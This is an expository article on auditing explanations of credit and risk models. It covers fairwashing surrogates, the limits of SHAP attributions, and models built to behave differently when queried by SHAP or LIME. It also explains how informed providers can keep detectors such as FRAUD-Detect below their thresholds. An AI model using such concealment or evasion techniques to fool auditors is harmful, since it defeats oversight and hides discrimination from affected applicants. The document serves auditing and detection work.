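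The counterfactual is easy to refute because it covers only one case. The bank hasn't said what would happen at £44,000 or £50,000, or whether a different address would have been enough. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals become informative if the recipient knows a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose that a loan requires a score of at least 60. The bank says that the applicant would score 64 with an income of £45,000, and it guarantees that a £1,000 change in income never changes the score by more than two points. Together, these statements imply that every applicant who is otherwise like her and earns between £43,000 and £45,000 must also get the loan.

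SHAP values are much harder to check. An auditor can confirm that the three numbers in the earlier example, −12, −6 and +3, add up to −15, the applicant's distance from the average score. But the total would be the same if the bank had moved five points from her postcode to her income. To catch that, the auditor must recalculate the values. A model with 12 features has 4,096 combinations of features to keep or replace, so an exact calculation with 100 reference cases takes about 410,000 queries. Sampling reduces the number of queries but adds a margin of error, so the auditor could miss a small falsehood.

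A surrogate model is meant to predict the bank's decisions for all applicants, so an auditor can learn more about the bank from it than from a letter to one applicant. But a single wrong prediction doesn't disprove the stated fidelity, because 92 per cent allows for 8 mismatches in every 100 cases. If the auditor checked 200 randomly chosen decisions and found 30 mismatches instead of the expected 16, she could be fairly confident that the bank had overstated the fidelity.

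### When correct attributions mislead

Even if the auditor recalculates the SHAP values and finds them correct, she may be unable to infer how the model would respond if the applicant's data changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

The simplest case is a model that uses only income. SHAP then gives income the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average score in the reference data. If she scores 45 and the average is 60, income gets −15. Suppose a small raise would increase her score in one model and reduce it in another. Both models can still produce the same score for her and the same average if the people in the reference data earn much more or much less than she does. Income gets −15 in both because the attribution depends only on her current score and the scores of people with very different incomes,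 so it doesn't show whether a small raise would help her.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. Their result covers any attribution method with two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, and a feature that acts independently of the others gets the attribution it would get on its own. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which follows the model's response along a path from a reference case to the applicant.

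Now imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the model behaves in a particular way near the applicant, such as raising her score when her income rises. Sensitivity is the probability that she detects the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the probability that she reports no such behaviour when it is absent. For sufficiently flexible models, the theorem gives, in the worst case:

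sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. Agreement between methods does not help, because Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model for the same reference data with whatever behaviour they like near the applicant. Every method with the two properties will still give its feature the same misleading number. If SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree, both may be wrong in the same way.

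A worst case need not be common, so they also tested small neural networks on eight datasets, one of them about credit applications. They used each explanation method to judge whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Some simpler methods, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not on images. The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour these methods recover correctly. The auditor's best protection is therefore either to know that the model is simple or to query it directly. They calculated that about 20,000 queries would reveal, with over 90 per cent sensitivity, whether a smoothly varying model responds noticeably to small changes in any of ten features.

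The auditor therefore cannot conclude that a raise would have helped the applicant more than a move, even though all three attributions in the worked example supported "income outweighs postcode". If she wants to know about postcodes, the bank should tell her what the model would have decided had the applicant lived somewhere else.

### Choosing a model for its explanations

A provider can also train many models of similar accuracy and use the one whose explanations look best. In the critics' breast cancer experiment, one type of model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while another type, with similar accuracy, had none. The choice of model can therefore determine whether a simple explanation exists.

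Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, call this practice x-hacking and measure the opportunity for it. They collect the models that perform close to the best and find the feature that is among the few most important in the largest share of them. Their score is the share of models in which that feature does not rank so highly. A score of 0.6 means that even the most widely shared feature ranks that highly in only 40 per cent of the models.

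One study compared two popular programs that train many models automatically, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. H2O's good models disagreed more about which features mattered, so its users had more freedom to pick a convenient explanation. The comparison was not quite even, because memory problems forced the team to limit H2O to 20 models at a time.

For an auditor, a score of zero is a weaker assurance than Woźnica and colleagues suggest. They treat it as a guarantee that nobody can manipulate the explanation without losing accuracy, but all the good models might agree that income is important and still disagree completely about postcode. A bank has no reason to hide its use of income, so it could admit to that and pick a good model that gives postcode a small attribution.

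Whether such a choice harms anyone depends on what the model does. If the bank picks a model that actually relies less on postcodes, applicants in disfavoured districts benefit, whatever the bank's motive. But the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues allows for a model in which postcode gets a small attribution and changing the postcode still reverses the decision. The two models could have identical SHAP values, but an auditor could tell them apart by resubmitting the same application with a different postcode.

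## What does a falsely favourable summary of a model cost its author?

If a bank offers a surrogate model that treats two groups more equally than its real model does, some of the surrogate's predictions must be wrong. An auditor can calculate the minimum number of wrong predictions from the approval rates and group sizes.

### Counting the contradictions

Suppose a bank's model approves 40 of 100 applicants in group A and 60 of 100 in group B, a parity gap of 20 percentage points. The bank summarises the model with a surrogate that approves both groups at the same rate. Each prediction that differs from the model's changes one group's approval rate by one point, so the surrogate must differ from the model in at least 20 of the 200 cases. Its fidelity is therefore at most 90 per cent.

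If the surrogate makes only 20 errors, each one either approves someone in A whom the model refused or refuses someone in B whom the model approved. An error in the opposite direction would widen the gap, and it would take another error to offset it.

An honest surrogate can have the same fidelity, because a simple rule rarely reproduces a complex model exactly. Suppose the surrogate gets a tenth of the model's approvals and a tenth of its refusals wrong in each group.

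| | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: refusals turned into approvals | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Group A: approvals turned into refusals | 4 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Group B: refusals turned into approvals | 4 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Group B: approvals turned into refusals | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Approval rates in A and B | 42% and 58% | 50% and 50% |
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |

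An auditor who asks only for the fidelity cannot tell these surrogates apart. She has to sort the errors by group and direction.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that a surrogate changes the parity gap by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors, where a wrong approval counts as +1, a wrong refusal as −1 and a correct prediction as 0. For the fairwashed surrogate, the averages are +0.10 in A and −0.10 in B, which accounts for all 20 points. For the honest surrogate, they are +0.02 and −0.02, so even it makes the gap look 4 points smaller than it is.

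### How much a given fidelity can hide

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the deception. If an auditor has confirmed a surrogate's fidelity, she knows that it hides no more than this:

largest hidden gap = (1 − fidelity) ÷ smaller group's share of applicants

| Fidelity | Smaller group is 50% of applicants | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4 points | 8 points | 20 points |
| 95% | 10 points | 20 points | 50 points |
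| 92% | 16 points | 32 points | 80 points |
| 90% | 20 points | 40 points | 100 points |

A summary with a fidelity of 92 per cent can still hide a gap of 16 percentage points between two groups of equal size. If the smaller group is a tenth of the applicants, the same fidelity rules out almost no gap. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) derive the same minimum rate of disagreement for a provider that falsifies its answers to an auditor, and also note that unequal groups make manipulation much easier.

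A misleading surrogate therefore loses the least overall fidelity when the group it misrepresents is small. Suppose that only 20 of the 200 applicants belong to group A and the model approves 8 of them, still 40 per cent. If the surrogate wrongly approves four more, the group's approval rate rises to 60 per cent. The surrogate's overall fidelity is then 98 per cent, but its fidelity within group A is only 80 per cent. A regulator could remove most of this advantage by requiring a separate fidelity figure for each group.

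The arithmetic applies only to surrogates that misstate decisions. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) proves that a decision tree can match every decision and still make a question about group membership look unimportant. Counting approvals by group would still expose the discrimination.

### The price in practice

Aïvodji and colleagues coined the word "fairwashing" in 2019. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) measured how much fidelity a fairwashed surrogate must lose.

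The researchers used four public datasets: US census incomes, a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, COMPAS records of Florida defendants, and data on Taiwanese credit card customers. On each dataset, they trained four types of model to predict outcomes such as who would reoffend or default. They then looked for surrogates that a company could show to a group of people demanding an explanation.

Surrogates with less than half the model's unfairness kept fidelity above 92 per cent on the census data, 96 per cent on the marketing data, 81 per cent on COMPAS and 90 per cent on the credit card data. These figures are for logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs, and they hold for all four definitions of unfairness in the study, including the parity gap. Fairwashing was not the main reason for the lower figure on COMPAS, since surrogates without any fairness requirement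 had only slightly higher fidelity there.

This is less surprising given how few predictions would have to change. The credit card models had parity gaps of only 2 or 3 points, so a surrogate could in principle halve the gap by changing fewer than 1 per cent of its predictions. On COMPAS the gaps were 24 to 28 points, and halving them requires errors in at most about 7 per cent of cases. A surrogate that already gets 15 per cent of cases wrong may be able to halve the gap by changing which cases it gets wrong, without making more errors.

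Aïvodji and colleagues tested fairwashed surrogates on cases they had set aside, and the surrogates matched the model's decisions about as often there as in the original group. Fidelity fell considerably for only a fraction of the surrogates, so an auditor who tried them on people the company had not prepared for would have missed most of them.

She might also wait for the company to replace its model, then check whether the old surrogate still fits. In one census example, a fairwashed surrogate agreed with a neural network in 95 per cent of cases and with three other types of model in 93 to 95 per cent. In some other combinations, the surrogate did not fit the new model. All four models in the census example had learned from the same data, so it doesn't show that a surrogate would still fit after a change in the bank's customers or lending policy.

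The 2021 study concludes that fidelity, and changes in fidelity, are poor evidence of honesty. It also suggests, as a guess, that a fairwashed surrogate might have low fidelity for particular subgroups, and that someone with enough examples of honest and fairwashed surrogates could perhaps learn to detect fairwashing from this pattern.

### A test based on errors by group

Two members of that team soon helped to develop such a test, called FRAUD-Detect, which Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022). In their scenario, customers who suspect bias give an auditor their data and the decisions they received. The auditor demands a surrogate from the company and compares its predictions with those decisions.

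This partly answers the critics' argument that an auditor needs query access to learn whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, because here she needs to query only the surrogate. She must also know which group each customer belongs to and trust that the decisions are genuine and that the company has not manipulated the outcome data.

The test rests on a theorem about two error rates. Let T be the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and F the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate wrongly approves. Within each group,

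surrogate's approval rate = T × model's approval rate + F × model's refusal rate

If T and F are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

surrogate's parity gap = model's parity gap × (T − F)

The surrogate therefore understates the model's gap by (1 + F − T) times its size. In the honest column of the first table, T is 0.9 and F is 0.1, so the surrogate understates the 20-point gap by 20 × 0.2 = 4 points. The understatement is zero only if the model is fair or the surrogate is perfect, so an imperfect surrogate that errs equally often in both groups always makes an unfair model look somewhat fairer, even if nobody intended it.

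Shamsabadi and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely is slightly too strong, because it holds only if the error rates are equal between the groups. Suppose the surrogate makes five wrong approvals and five wrong refusals in each group. Its approval rates then match the model's exactly, at 40 and 60 per cent, because a small difference in error rates between the groups happens to cancel the unavoidable part of the fairwashing.

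The theorem shows that deliberate fairwashing must appear as differences between the groups in T or F, because anything a surrogate hides beyond the unavoidable part comes from those differences. An auditor who measures both rates in both groups therefore has all the information that a test of this kind can use.

### From error rates to an alarm

FRAUD-Detect lists four rates for each group, namely T, F, and what remains of each when subtracted from 1. It then combines the differences into a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another:

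divergence = sum over the four rates of (rate in A) × ln(rate in A ÷ rate in B)

If the groups have identical error rates, every logarithm is zero and so is the divergence. The divergence is about 0.02 for the surrogate that reproduces the model's approval rates exactly. A fairwashed surrogate that also makes some ordinary mistakes might keep 38 of A's 40 approvals and add 12 wrong ones, and keep 48 of B's 60 approvals and add 2 wrong ones. It would then approve 50 per cent of each group, with a fidelity of 86 per cent and a divergence of about 0.23. The auditor raises the alarm if the divergence exceeds a threshold she has chosen.

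The formula has two weaknesses. It ignores direction, so it can also flag a surrogate that exaggerates the model's unfairness. And it becomes infinite if one of B's rates is zero and A's is not, as happens with the fairwashed surrogate in the first table. With only a few dozen complainants, an honest surrogate could easily make no errors of one kind in one group by luck.

### What the test caught

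Shamsabadi and colleagues tried the method on the census, marketing and COMPAS data. They trained four types of model (neural networks, random forests and two kinds of boosted trees) and summarised each using logistic regression and decision trees as surrogates. They repeated every experiment with ten random splits. The people demanding explanations were a random sixth of each dataset. Real complainants are unlikely to be a random sample, so an actual audit would be harder.

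The divergence generally rose as the surrogates hid more of the parity gap. When decision trees summarised a random forest on COMPAS, halving the surrogate's parity gap quadrupled the divergence. This supports the guess from 2021 that the manipulation leaves a trace in the errors on particular groups.

In the more demanding experiment, the provider had full knowledge of the test. The team searched for the fairest-looking logistic regression that kept high fidelity and stayed below the auditor's threshold. On COMPAS, one model had a parity gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the provider could show a surrogate with no gap and escape detection, but with a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107.

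Shamsabadi and colleagues describe the test as robust against an informed provider and say that such a provider is left with a gap of more than 10 points. On COMPAS, the gap stays above 10 points at the stricter threshold but not at the looser one. Even at 0.1, the provider can hide half of the real gap. On the census data, the search did not reach the true minimum, so a more capable provider might have hidden more of the gap than the results suggest.

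### The false alarms

A threshold of 0.1 also harms honest providers, because an auditor who used it would accuse many providers whose surrogates had hidden almost nothing. In the COMPAS results, the average divergence for very mild fairwashing, which the team rated at 5 per cent, was already between 0.10 and 0.17, above this threshold for all eight combinations of model and surrogate. With a threshold of 0.2, the auditor would accuse far fewer of these providers, but an informed provider could then hide everything.

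The results for one combination allow a rough estimate of how strongly an alarm points to severe rather than mild fairwashing. The divergence averaged 0.101 (standard deviation 0.029) with mild fairwashing and 0.164 (standard deviation 0.075) with fairwashing rated at 50 per cent. If the values follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.1 would flag about 51 per cent of the mild cases and 80 per cent of the severe ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. A threshold of 0.15 would flag about 5 and 57 per cent, a ratio above 10. Ten runs are too few for precise figures, and the provider in these runs did not know about the test. A provider that knew the threshold would stay below it, so a surrogate that passes offers little reassurance.

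No single threshold works everywhere. On the marketing data, the average divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 for mild fairwashing and 0.03 to 0.06 for severe. A threshold of 0.1 would usually have missed both, and no other threshold would have separated them well. The models had parity gaps of only 7 to 10 points, so there was less unfairness to hide or find.

Shamsabadi and colleagues recommend a threshold just above the unavoidable part of the gap. This is a weak guide, since the honest surrogate in the first table hides an unavoidable 4 points yet has a divergence of zero. Honest surrogates instead set off alarms because their errors often happen to be uneven.

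Balagopalan and colleagues built honest surrogates for models that predict income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, and measured how unevenly they fit different groups. For surrogates that summarise a whole model, fidelity differed between groups by 0.1 to 7.4 percentage points. The differences in average signed error, which determine how far a surrogate shifts the parity gap, ranged from 0.1 to 4.9 points. The largest difference in signed error was on the bar exam data, which has five racial groups, and those on the other three datasets were at most 2 points.

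Given these figures, an auditor should probably look at the signed errors before the divergence. A surrogate that makes a gap look 2 points smaller could easily have been built honestly. One that makes it look 10 points smaller would be well outside the range Balagopalan and colleagues found, but they tested only two types of model and two types of surrogate, so that range is not a legal standard of honest error.

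They also found the biggest differences in fidelity between groups where the models were least fair. When they retrained a bar exam model so that its parity gap fell from 14 to 9 points, a decision tree's fidelity gap between groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. If this pattern holds generally, false alarms will mostly involve providers with unfair models. An auditor who wrongly suspected such a provider of dishonesty would still have good reason to investigate its model.

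### What an auditor can conclude from a surrogate

The 2021 and 2022 studies are compatible because one measured fidelity over all cases and the other compared errors between groups. Together they imply that a provider can produce a flattering surrogate without a suspicious loss of overall fidelity, but that a large deception usually makes the errors differ between groups. The auditor should therefore treat high overall fidelity as weak evidence of fairness and ask for the errors by group. If the surrogate passes a strict test on those errors, she can rule out some of the larger deceptions. On COMPAS, a surrogate that passed at 0.1 with a gap of 11 points could still have come from a model with a gap of 21.

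An auditor who has the customers' decisions can find the gap without the surrogate, by counting the 40 approvals and the 60 herself. The surrogate gives her evidence about the provider. If a bank's summary favours the bank much more than honest summaries do, she has a reason to distrust its other explanations, including those she can't check.

Neither study appears to have been directly retested since 2025. In their January 2026 review of the field, Hinns and colleagues still treat large differences in fidelity between groups as a possible sign of fairwashing, and add that an imperfect surrogate will always show some difference. The arithmetic does not depend on the type of model and will not go out of date, but the measured thresholds could, because they come from small models trained on public datasets, with no real provider trying to pass an audit.

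A bank can hide a large gap among its surrogate's errors only if people accept a surrogate that makes many errors, so better surrogates would leave less room for deception. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, had GPT-6 Astra write summaries of medical models that it could only query, and on average these accounted for 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' scores. But the typical summary had 128 terms, far more than an applicant could read. If a bank must keep its summary short, the summary will always make some errors, and the bank can choose whom they favour.

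## Can an auditor detect a system that behaves differently when it is being explained?

A misleading surrogate contradicts some of the provider's real decisions, which an auditor can count, but a misleading attribution may contradict very few. SHAP and LIME query the model on artificial cases made by altering real ones, and a dishonest provider's system may treat these differently from real cases. Slack and colleagues fooled both methods this way.

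Such a system follows one rule for real people and another for artificial ones, so an auditor can look for the inconsistency.

### Comparing artificial cases with real ones

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) introduces a test for an auditor who can query the system and has her own collection of realistic cases.

She first submits those cases and records the decisions. This lets her score how unusual any other decision is, given what the system decided about similar real people. For each case, she finds the 15 most similar real ones and separates those that got the same decision from those that got the opposite one. She then measures how far away each group is:

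score = distance to the opposite group ÷ (distance to the opposite group + distance to the same group)

Suppose the system approves an applicant. If the similar people it approved are at a distance of 1 and those it refused are at a distance of 3, the score is 3 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.75, so the approval looks ordinary. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.25. If the system refused all 15 similar people, the score is 0.

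Next, the auditor scores two sets of decisions. One set concerns real cases that she had kept aside, and the other concerns the artificial cases that SHAP or LIME generates around them. She compares the two distributions of scores by the area under their cumulative curves. Because the scores run from 0 to 1, this amounts to comparing averages:

alarm score = average score of real cases − average score of artificial cases

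If the system applies a different rule to artificial cases, many of its decisions about them will conflict with its decisions about similar real people. The average score of the artificial cases then falls and the alarm score rises. The auditor raises the alarm when the alarm score passes a threshold.

An auditor can also try to repair the explanation. Before SHAP or LIME calculates its attributions, she discards the artificial cases with suspiciously low scores and generates replacements until she has enough.

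### What the test caught

Carmichael and Scheirer used three datasets: COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime, which combines American census and police data to predict local rates of violent crime. The concealing systems decided real cases entirely by race, or by sex on German Credit. The researchers tried two versions of the concealment on two of the datasets.

| Alarm scores | SHAP, nothing concealed | SHAP, concealment | LIME, nothing concealed | LIME, concealment |
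|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.30 |
| German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.13 and 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 and 0.12 |

With SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 would have caught every concealing system without a false alarm. With LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12 to do the same. LIME's artificial cases are less realistic, so decisions about them look unusual even when the provider hides nothing.

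The margin for LIME is too narrow to rely on. Over ten repetitions, the alarm scores typically varied by 0.01 or 0.02. If they follow a bell curve, the open system on COMPAS would score higher than a concealing system on Communities and Crime in roughly a quarter of comparisons. A separate threshold for each dataset would work better, but to set one, an auditor would need to know what an open system scores on that data, and she may have only the provider's system.

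The perfect record also rests on few systems. For each explanation method, five systems concealed something and three did not. A test that wrongly flagged half of all systems that conceal nothing would still clear all three one time in eight.

The repair mostly worked. The attributions were almost the same as those for a system that concealed nothing, and race or sex again ranked as the most important feature. The exception was one version of the concealment from LIME on Communities and Crime, where race appeared more often as the second most important feature but did not regain first place. The alarm score in that case was 0.12, barely high enough for the test to detect the concealment.

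In the same experiments, systems that hid their rule from SHAP could not always apply it to real cases, because they sometimes mistook real cases for artificial ones or the reverse. On German Credit, only 83 per cent of real customers got the decision that the hidden rule required. On the other two datasets the figure was 91 to 99 per cent. Systems that hid their rule from LIME applied it to at least 99 per cent of real cases. A provider that expects an audit with SHAP must therefore give up some of the discrimination it is trying to protect, which is a further reason for auditors to prefer SHAP here.

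In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and then tested combinations of the two methods. Some combinations revealed the concealed bias substantially better than the original methods. This makes sense if concealment designed for one method's artificial cases works less well on the other's.

### What the auditor needs, and what she may miss

The test does not need much data. On COMPAS, its scoring hardly got worse when the auditor used only a tenth of the real cases, and the alarm score stabilized after about 1,000 artificial ones. But realistic cases can be expensive to collect, a provider may charge for queries, and a sudden increase in queries could reveal the audit.

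Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a provider that conceals its rule only some of the time. The alarm score is an average, so occasional concealment would raise it only slightly. If the system on COMPAS hid its rule from SHAP in a tenth of explanations, its alarm score would rise from −0.02 to only about 0.00, no higher than an open system's. But the other nine-tenths of its explanations would still name race, so occasional concealment is useful mainly to a provider that can predict which explanations someone will read.

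### Asking only about realistic cases

An auditor could also avoid giving the system any artificial cases to recognise. Carmichael and Scheirer describe several attempts to do this by changing how SHAP or LIME generates its cases. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues developed Neighborhood SHAP, which compares each person only with similar people. Shrotri and colleagues had experts specify which combinations of values are possible, and Vu, Mai and Thai altered cases in ways that keep them closer to the real data. All three reduced the effect of the concealment. The experts' rules take work to write and apply only to data with distinct categories. It is unclear how good Neighborhood SHAP's explanations are otherwise.

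*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) submits no new cases to the system. It starts from decisions the system has already made and works out how well each feature predicts them. Suppose a bank approves half of all applicants but only 30 per cent of women. Learning only that an applicant is a woman should lower someone's estimate of her chance of approval from 50 to 30 per cent.

To do this for many features at once, the method fits a simple formula to the whole set of decisions:

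estimated chance of approval = F(baseline + sum of the contributions of the known features)

F turns the sum into a probability. During fitting, the method repeatedly hides a random selection of features, so that the formula has to give a reasonable estimate from the rest. The explanation ranks the feature with the largest contribution, positive or negative, as the most important.

Rawal and colleagues tested the method on systems that conceal their rules, like those in the earlier experiments. The table gives the share of explanations that named the hidden feature, race or sex, as the most important one. In each pair of columns, the system concealed its rule from the method on the left.

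| | SHAP | Rule of Thumb | LIME | Rule of Thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS, version 1 | 1.9% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| COMPAS, version 2 | 35% | 100% | 0.3% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime, version 1 | 4% | 90.5% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Communities and Crime, version 2 | 1% | 90% | 0% | 91% |

Even in SHAP's best result, the 35 per cent on COMPAS, more explanations named a harmless feature that the system had used as cover.

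These systems were easy to catch with a method based on real decisions, because each one decided by race or sex alone and that feature predicted its decisions almost perfectly. An auditor who counted approvals for men and women would have found the same thing in minutes. A real lender might combine a small penalty for women with a dozen legitimate considerations, and these experiments do not show how often Rule of Thumb would detect that penalty.

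### Predicting a decision and causing it

A feature can also predict decisions that it does not influence. The bank that approves 30 per cent of women might look only at income, and 30 per cent of women might earn enough to be approved. When the method hides income during fitting, sex helps to predict the decision, so the method gives sex part of the credit. An auditor would be wrong to take this as proof that the model uses sex.

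Rawal and colleagues treat this property as an advantage, because it lets them include features that the system never received. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-nano, pick out IT workers from CVs, then added each candidate's race, gender and political orientation to the explanation. All three had negligible importance. The same procedure could reveal that a lender's decisions closely follow race even though race is missing from its records, but it could not show whether the cause was postcodes, incomes or something else.

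Rule of Thumb can also miss unequal treatment that cancels out. In the version for tabular data, the contribution of sex is the same for every woman. Suppose a bank penalises women in the north and favours them by the same amount in the south. If the two groups of women are the same size, knowing an applicant's sex alone does not help to predict the decision, and the contribution of sex is zero. The auditor would have to analyse the regions separately to detect this.

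The method's greatest practical advantage is that it works without query access. By default, SHAP needs 500 extra queries to explain one decision and LIME needs 5,000. Rawal and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act normally gives regulators access to a system's datasets but doesn't let them submit new cases to it. Without query access, auditors often train a model to imitate the provider's decisions and explain that model instead.

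In 2021, journalists at The Markup built a model that imitated Amazon's choices to investigate whether the company favoured its own products in search results. Rawal and colleagues repeated this with five imitations, which were right 69 to 72 per cent of the time. SHAP ranked Amazon's own brands as the most important feature overall in every imitation, but what came next varied, so Amazon could have blamed any awkward finding on the choice of imitation. Rule of Thumb also ranked Amazon's brands first, and often ranked products sold by Amazon second. It removes the freedom to choose among five imitations, but still leaves Amazon some defence because its formula is itself a simple model of Amazon's choices.

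As with FRAUD-Detect, all of this assumes that the recorded decisions are genuine, so the auditor is safer if she gets them from the customers.

### Training a model to resist manipulation

Someone other than the provider may also want a false explanation. A fraudster could alter a document in a way that nobody sees but that makes the model give a wrong answer and the explanation point to the wrong part of the page. The standard protection against such wrong answers is adversarial training, in which developers alter inputs to fool their own model and then train it to answer them correctly.

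Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested whether adversarial training also protects explanations (*On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, 2026). They trained models to classify small photographs of things such as ships and frogs, and explained the results with GradCAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that mattered most. An attacker could make an unprotected model misclassify every picture and also forge the explanation in 99 per cent of cases.

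Ordinary adversarial training worked better than two defences designed specifically for explanations. Attackers who tried to forge the explanation without changing the classification never succeeded against any of the three ordinary versions. The training also protected against kinds of attack that the developers had not prepared for. But it reduced the models' accuracy on unaltered pictures from about 92 per cent to between 75 and 80 per cent. Across all the defences in the study, the loss of accuracy ranged from 5 to 22 percentage points.

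A lender would probably not accept such a loss, though nobody knows whether the loss would be as large on tables of financial data. The bigger limitation for an auditor is that the provider does the adversarial training. An honest bank can use it to protect its explanations from outsiders, but it does not protect an auditor from a bank that wants its own explanations to mislead.

The Karlsruhe results suggest that defences in general may do worse against attacks they haven't been tested on. Both specialised defences had looked promising in earlier tests, but those tests covered a narrower range of attacks. Carmichael and Scheirer likewise tested their detector against only one family of concealment methods.

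### When the concealment leaves no anomaly

*Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) reports that this detector did not catch a form of concealment built into the model itself, although the hidden features still changed more than 90 per cent of the decisions they targeted.

An auditor can still find a feature with such a large effect by resubmitting applications with only that feature changed. If the change reverses nine decisions in ten, testing two applications this way will reveal the effect 99 per cent of the time. A provider could defeat this test only by reducing the feature's effect, so any effect it still hid would be smaller.

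But the auditor has to think of the feature first. This is easy with sex or race, because discrimination law lists them. A hidden preference, perhaps for friends of the management, might instead depend on an unremarkable combination of details. If a model has 12 features that can each take ten values, there are 120 single values to test, 6,600 pairs and 220,000 combinations of three. Direct testing is therefore a good way to find concealed discrimination, but it is unlikely to find a secret arrangement that nobody suspects.

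The altered application must also look real. In the census data, changing only a husband's sex produces a female husband, and a system that treats artificial cases differently might detect that the record is artificial. The auditor can reduce this risk by changing related entries as well, or by finding two real applicants who differ in little besides sex.

An auditor with query access should use both anomaly detection and direct testing, because they fail in different circumstances. Anomaly detection can expose some concealment even when she doesn't know which feature the provider is hiding. Direct testing requires her to think of the feature first, but it can then expose that feature no matter how well the provider has hidden it from the anomaly detector.

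### How much an alarm or a clean result should change her mind

Suppose, using invented figures, that one provider in five conceals something. The detector flags 90 per cent of providers using the form of concealment it was designed to find, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of open providers. It flags no more than 5 per cent of providers using newer forms. The value of its results then depends on how many concealing providers still use the older form.

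| Concealing providers that use the older form | Probability of concealment after an alarm | Probability of concealment after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82% | 3% |
| Half | 70% | 12% |
| One in ten | 40% | 19% |

If every concealing provider uses the older form, a clean result is strong evidence against concealment. If only one in ten does, a clean result lowers the probability of concealment only from 20 per cent to 19, while an alarm still doubles it. Providers can read the research too, so a clean result is likely to lose its value before an alarm does. A clean result shows only that the auditor did not find the kind of inconsistency she looked for. It gives her no reason to think that the provider treats men and women equally, because a system can discriminate openly and still pass. In the 2022 experiments, systems that concealed nothing needed only to be consistent to pass.

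An alarm shows that the system's decisions about artificial cases do not fit its decisions about similar real people. This is a good reason to distrust SHAP and LIME explanations of that system, but it does not prove discrimination. Carmichael and Scheirer note that a company might disguise its model to protect people's privacy or to stop competitors from copying it. A model may also behave oddly on unrealistic cases without anyone intending it, as LIME's scores for the open systems suggest. Before making an accusation, the auditor should ask the provider why the decisions differ and compare the system's real decisions across groups.

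If the provider has no innocent reason for the system behaving differently when it is being explained, the difference suggests that somebody knew there was something to hide. Approval rates cannot show this, because a gap between men and women could result from carelessness. To detect the difference, the auditor needs only SHAP's artificial cases, so she does not have to believe any of its attributions.

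## Do contradictions between explanations expose false ones?

Anomaly detection and direct testing require someone to submit cases to the provider's system. A refused applicant usually can't do that, but she can compare her letter with other people's. If the bank invented its reasons, the reason it gave her may not fit how it treated someone else.

### The bouncer's problem

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses a club bouncer as an analogy for a company that explains its own decisions. The bouncer turns people away because of the colour of their skin. This is illegal, so he tells one of them that the problem is her white shoes. She can see that her shoes are white, but she can't check whether he refuses everyone who wears white shoes. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can expose such a lie from a single explanation, because some innocent rule always fits one person's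 case.

If she then sees him admit someone else in white shoes, she knows that white shoes were not the real reason, or at least not the whole reason.

The published version of the paper, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), has a fuller example. A club admits people in disguise only if they are under 60, and it wants to hide the age limit. Two guests, aged 49 and 62, arrive in disguise and white socks. The bouncer lets the younger one in, saying that the club allows disguised people, and turns the older one away, saying that it does not. Each guest hears a plausible reason, but the two reasons cannot both be true.

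### Why such a pair must exist

Suppose a bank is willing to name some of the features its model uses, such as income and debt, but wants to hide others, such as sex. If any two possible applicants who matched on every feature it is willing to name would always get the same decision, the other features would never affect a decision, and the bank would have nothing to hide.

So if sex affects the decision, at least two possible applicants must match on every feature the bank is willing to name but get opposite decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. Any reason that mentions only income and debt and is true of the refused applicant is also true of the accepted one, so it cannot be a rule that the bank follows.

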